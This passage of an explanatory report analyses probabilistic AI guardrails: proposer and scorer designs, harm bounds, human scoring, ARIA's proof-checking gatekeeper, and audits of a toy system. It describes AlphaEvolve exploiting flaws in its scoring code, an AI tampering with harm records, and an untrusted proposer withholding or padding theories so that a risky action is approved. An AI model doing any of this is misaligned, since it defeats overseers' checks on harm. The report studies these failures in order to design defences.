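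A fixed scorer can also be wrong. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Some of their checks tested only selected points for a condition that had to hold at every point. A function that should never be negative could pass such a check by dipping below zero only between the tested points. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns that AlphaEvolve optimizes whatever the scoring code measures.

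A stricter score can slow the search. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results with a score that changed gradually as a candidate approached a solution. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that without a smooth, carefully shaped score, such searches tend to stall or exploit loopholes. Designers can avoid much of this trade-off by using a gradual score to guide the search and an exact check to accept the result, as Dupont and colleagues did.

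The method extends to scientific theories that can be written as programs. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), the proposer is a coding agent that rewrites programs for calculating scattering amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists predict the results of particle collisions. An evaluator, whose code the agent cannot change, applies fixed correctness tests and decides which programs to keep.

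For a guardrail, each theory would have to be a program that assigns a probability to every record in the data. A fixed interpreter could then compute the likelihoods exactly. A theory about one machine with good sensors might meet this condition, but one about a company's future behavior would have to specify probabilities for a huge number of unmentioned facts, and the wet-grass problem would recur inside the program.

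### Correcting the proposer's samples

Importance weighting is the standard correction for a proposer that produces some theories too often. It divides each theory's posterior probability by the probability that the proposer generates it. If the proposer generates a theory half as often as it should, each appearance of that theory counts double, but the correction can't restore a theory that never appears.

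Statisticians often judge such corrections by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each draw. It estimates how many independent draws from the posterior would be as informative as the weighted draws. A low value indicates that a few draws dominate the result.

This warning can mislead when a theory is missing, because the worse proposer can have the higher effective sample size. Suppose one proposer generates C in 1 percent of its draws and splits the rest equally between A and B. Each draw of C gets a weight of 20, and 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 215. A second proposer generates only A and B, half the time each. All its weights are equal, so 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of the full 1,000. The first proposer leads to an answer near 0.204 and the second to 0.03.

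Designers can keep any theory from being left out entirely by having ordinary code choose some theories at random. If the code makes 10 percent of the choices and picks evenly among A, B and C, a hundred draws will miss C at most 3.4 percent of the time. But with a million permitted theories, the same code would choose a particular one only once in ten million draws on average.

A Markov chain with exact scores could also start from the proposer's theories and edit them step by step. If the edits can reach every permitted theory, the chain eventually samples from the true posterior, whatever the proposer left out, though in a rich format this may take far too long.

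It is hard to prove that no important theory is missing from those proposed. Suppose the best proposed theory gives each of 500 yes-or-no observations a probability of 0.9. A theory that predicted all of them with certainty would have a likelihood about 2⁷⁶ times higher, so an unproposed theory could be up to 76 bits longer and still score as well as the best proposed one. Without some other limit on how well the observations can be predicted, a proof would require code to examine every theory up to that length.

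### Testing the proposer

Simulation-based calibration tests a whole system. In each trial, a tester draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it and runs the system on those data. Over many trials, the system should give the true theories the probabilities that a correct posterior would give them. In the toy system, C has a normalized prior of 1/9. If the proposer always omits C, the system will give the true theory no weight in about one trial in nine. Forty trials have a 99 percent chance of including at least one such case.

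The tester must draw from the prior without using the suspect proposer, or C will be missing from the test too. The method is also weak for long theories. A dangerous theory with a prior of one in a billion will almost never come up in a random test, even if the real data would give it substantial weight. Testers can write such theories by hand, but only for dangers they have thought of. A proposer that omits C only when it sees some feature of the real data could also pass the test.

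Another test replaces the proposer with one trained by a different team on different data, and keeps the scorer and the question the same. If the answer moves from 0.03 to 0.204, it depends on the choice of proposer. If it barely moves, the proposers may share a gap. Suppose each of three proposers misses C 10 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. If half of each proposer's misses come from the same gap in the training data, all three miss it at least 5 percent of the time.

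The designers could then pool the theories. With exact scores, C enters the average if at least one proposer finds it. But with a neural scorer, each additional proposer might also find theories that the scorer overrates.

Testers can estimate the margin more closely by training a proposer to make the answer as low as possible. If a thorough search lowers the toy estimate by only 0.02, ordinary selection is unlikely to lower it much more. The measured drop is a lower limit on the margin, since a better search might find a larger one.

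### Searching for a plausible theory of harm

An averaging guardrail depends on the proposer to include dangerous theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a guardrail that deliberately searches for them. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability that theory predicts, chooses the theory with the largest product, and uses its prediction as the estimate. In the toy system, the products are 0.004 for A, 0.020 for B and 0.180 for C, so the guardrail chooses C, reports a harm probability of 0.90 and blocks the action.

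The paper proves that if the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the harm probability under the true theory. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

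Real observations usually depend on one another, and an AI agent's actions change what it observes next. For these cases, the paper has a second rule:

1. Rank the theories by posterior.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it.
3. Report the highest harm probability that any kept theory predicts.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported value is at least the true theory's harm probability at every step. This is because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior doesn't rise on average, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior. The posterior then stays above α, so the rule keeps the true theory.

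The result depends heavily on α. In the toy system, C has a posterior of 0.2 and the total for all three theories is 1, so the rule keeps C if α is 0.2 or less. With α at 0.25, the rule drops C, reports 0.05 and allows the action. Guaranteeing the bound with 90 percent confidence in a world where C is true requires an α below about 0.011.

A very small α makes the guardrail extremely cautious. The paper's test was a simulated game with ten possible actions and at most 25 turns. Up to 1,024 theories described how the actions' features determined their rewards, and too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. Across 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In the middle range, it performed about as well as ordinary averaging.

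The method has an advantage when an AI could tamper with the record of harm. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so evidence can't distinguish them. With high probability, a small enough α keeps both theories. If tampering is harmful under the "harm occurred" theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any false record exists.

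The guarantee requires the permitted class to contain the true theory with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the bound guarantees nothing if this condition fails, and that checking the condition amounts to solving the original safety problem, because someone would have to verify that the system can model every detail of the world that matters for harm. This is an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text, so it carries little authority. But its description of the assumption matches the paper, and its objection is a good one for open-ended uses.

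The paper offers a partial answer for independent observations. If the class doesn't contain the true theory, the posterior can still converge on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. This helps with prediction, but the closest theory may describe ordinary operation very well and still be wrong about a rare accident, a case the harm bound doesn't cover.

The search also has to be good enough to find C. The paper lists fast search, computing the posterior and correcting for network errors among its open problems. According to the paper, the second rule's set of theories is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

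If the scores are exact, however, a dishonest proposer is easier to tolerate when proposers search for danger, because designers can run several and let any one of them raise an alarm. A dishonest proposer can withhold theories, but it can't remove a plausible theory that another has found.

### Scores from people

People could score the theories themselves. Paul Christiano proposed this in *Learning the Prior* (2020), and Beth Barnes explained and developed the idea as *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). The method searches for a readable hypothesis that does well on the sum of two human judgments:

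log prior(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here z is the hypothesis, and each yᵢ is a known answer to a question xᵢ. People judge how plausible z is and how probable the known answers are if z is true. They then use the best hypothesis to answer new questions. Networks learn to imitate these judgments, because people couldn't make all of them.

The aim is to control how a system generalizes. A network trained only on old records might learn a rule that happens to fit them but fails later. If the hypothesis is readable, a person can reject such a rule as implausible. The imitating networks make the kind of judgments people can spot-check, including on new questions.

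This covers the scorer better than an ordinary network does, but it is slow. At one minute per judgment, scoring a single theory on 10,000 records would take about 167 hours. People could score a random sample of 100 records and multiply the total by 100. But if the difference between two theories' log-likelihoods typically varies by 0.5 nats from record to record, the estimated total difference will have a standard error of about 500 nats. In the toy system, C leads A by only 0.69 nats, so sampled human scores couldn't determine C's weight, though they could separate a good theory from a terrible one.

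A search for hypotheses that people rate highly will also find ones that people overrate, much as language models exploit a learned reward model. Nobody could read a hypothesis long enough to summarize a whole science. Christiano proposes that AI systems help people evaluate such hypotheses in pieces, but people would then have to trust that help. Human scoring works best when the hypotheses are short and the records clearly favor one of them.

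### Proofs and a small trusted checker

Another approach is to ask the untrusted system for a proof. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, supports this work through its Safeguarded AI program. The program has £59 million in backing (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

In the original plan, described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), AI systems would help build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and teams of people would audit the model. Other AI systems would search for a proof that, in this model, the probability of serious harm stays below a limit. A formally verified checker would accept or reject the proof. The result would be a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI agent act only within proven limits.

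Nobody has to trust the system that writes the proofs, because an action stays blocked until the checker accepts one. Dalrymple also allowed a weaker kind of assurance, in which networks estimate probabilities under the model and become reliable only in the limit of enough computation, so the scorer's errors matter again.

The program has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had stopped selecting a dedicated machine learning team because he expected general AI systems to gain most of the necessary skills soon. He also argued that AI systems would find a trusted proof checker harder to exploit than ordinary tests, since a proof has to cover all cases.

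Nora Ammann now directs the program. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the plan, she says that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modeling and verification. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and ARIA has dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed cybersecurity funding as open and several of the theory projects as closed. The program is due to end in late 2027.

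Ammann expects that as verification improves, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. This matters for theory C because a correct proof that harm has a probability of at most 0.05 under theory B does not limit the probability of harm if C is right. If the proof has to cover every permitted theory, no valid proof of a limit below 0.90 exists in the toy system, so the action stays blocked. In a rich format, the same rule would block almost every action, because some permitted theory predicts disaster from nearly any of them.

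Proof checkers can also check only what AI systems can formalize. For one problem in the study by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the third system, so the researchers checked it by hand. A claim about an agent's intentions would be even harder to formalize, because someone would first have to define "intends".

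### Auditing the toy system

To keep the toy system's estimate of 0.204 above the threshold, the free components must not be able to lower it by 0.104 or more. The following audits assume that the prior, the data, the training process and the release code are sound.

One design combines exact scores with an unrestricted proposer. A, B and C are programs, a fixed interpreter runs them, and ordinary code computes the average. The proposer can lower the answer to 0.01 by supplying only A. The margin is 0.194, so the design fails.

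The designers could have code always include A, B and C, so that the proposer can no longer omit C. The proposer can still skew the estimate if the format permits longer versions of each theory that make the same predictions. Suppose each theory has 20 such versions, each three bits longer and therefore with an eighth of the original's weight. Including all of them leaves the correct average at 0.204. If the proposer supplies only the extra versions of A and B, their relative weights rise to 3.5 each while C's stays at 0.5. The estimate falls to 0.088, and the guardrail allows the action.

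Every score in that calculation is correct. Code that recognized equivalent programs could merge the versions, but no general method can recognize every equivalent pair. The rule from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* handles this case better because it compares C only with itself and the theories ranked above it. The longer versions rank below C, so C's share stays at 0.2. With α at 0.01, the rule keeps C, returns 0.90 and blocks the action. The proposer would need 48 additional versions of A or B, none longer than the originals, to exclude C.

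With the required list and this rule, the proposer can't get the action approved by adding longer theories. But the guardrail would also block the action if C's posterior were only 0.02, even though the average harm estimate would then be below 0.05. The list also doesn't protect against a danger that its writers didn't foresee.

**A coherent neural scorer with a free Explainer.** Here a network estimates the probabilities, and the system considers each of the Explainer's statements as both true and false. Suppose testers train an Explainer to lower the answer, and the largest drop they find is 0.02. If that is the true limit, the direct answer must be above 0.12 to keep the final estimate above the threshold.

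The answer is 0.03 + 0.87w, where w is C's weight, so w must stay above about 0.103. The scorer can therefore underrate C by at most 0.77 nats in total. If the errors add up over 500 observations, the bias can be at most about 0.0015 nats per observation.

A test could detect a bias that small. If the scorer's random errors are independent and about 0.02 nats, roughly 670 observations with known likelihoods would put the bias two standard errors from zero. But the testers can run it only on theories simple enough for an exact calculation. For a broad theory like C, they would have to assume that the scorer's bias is no larger than on the theories they can check.
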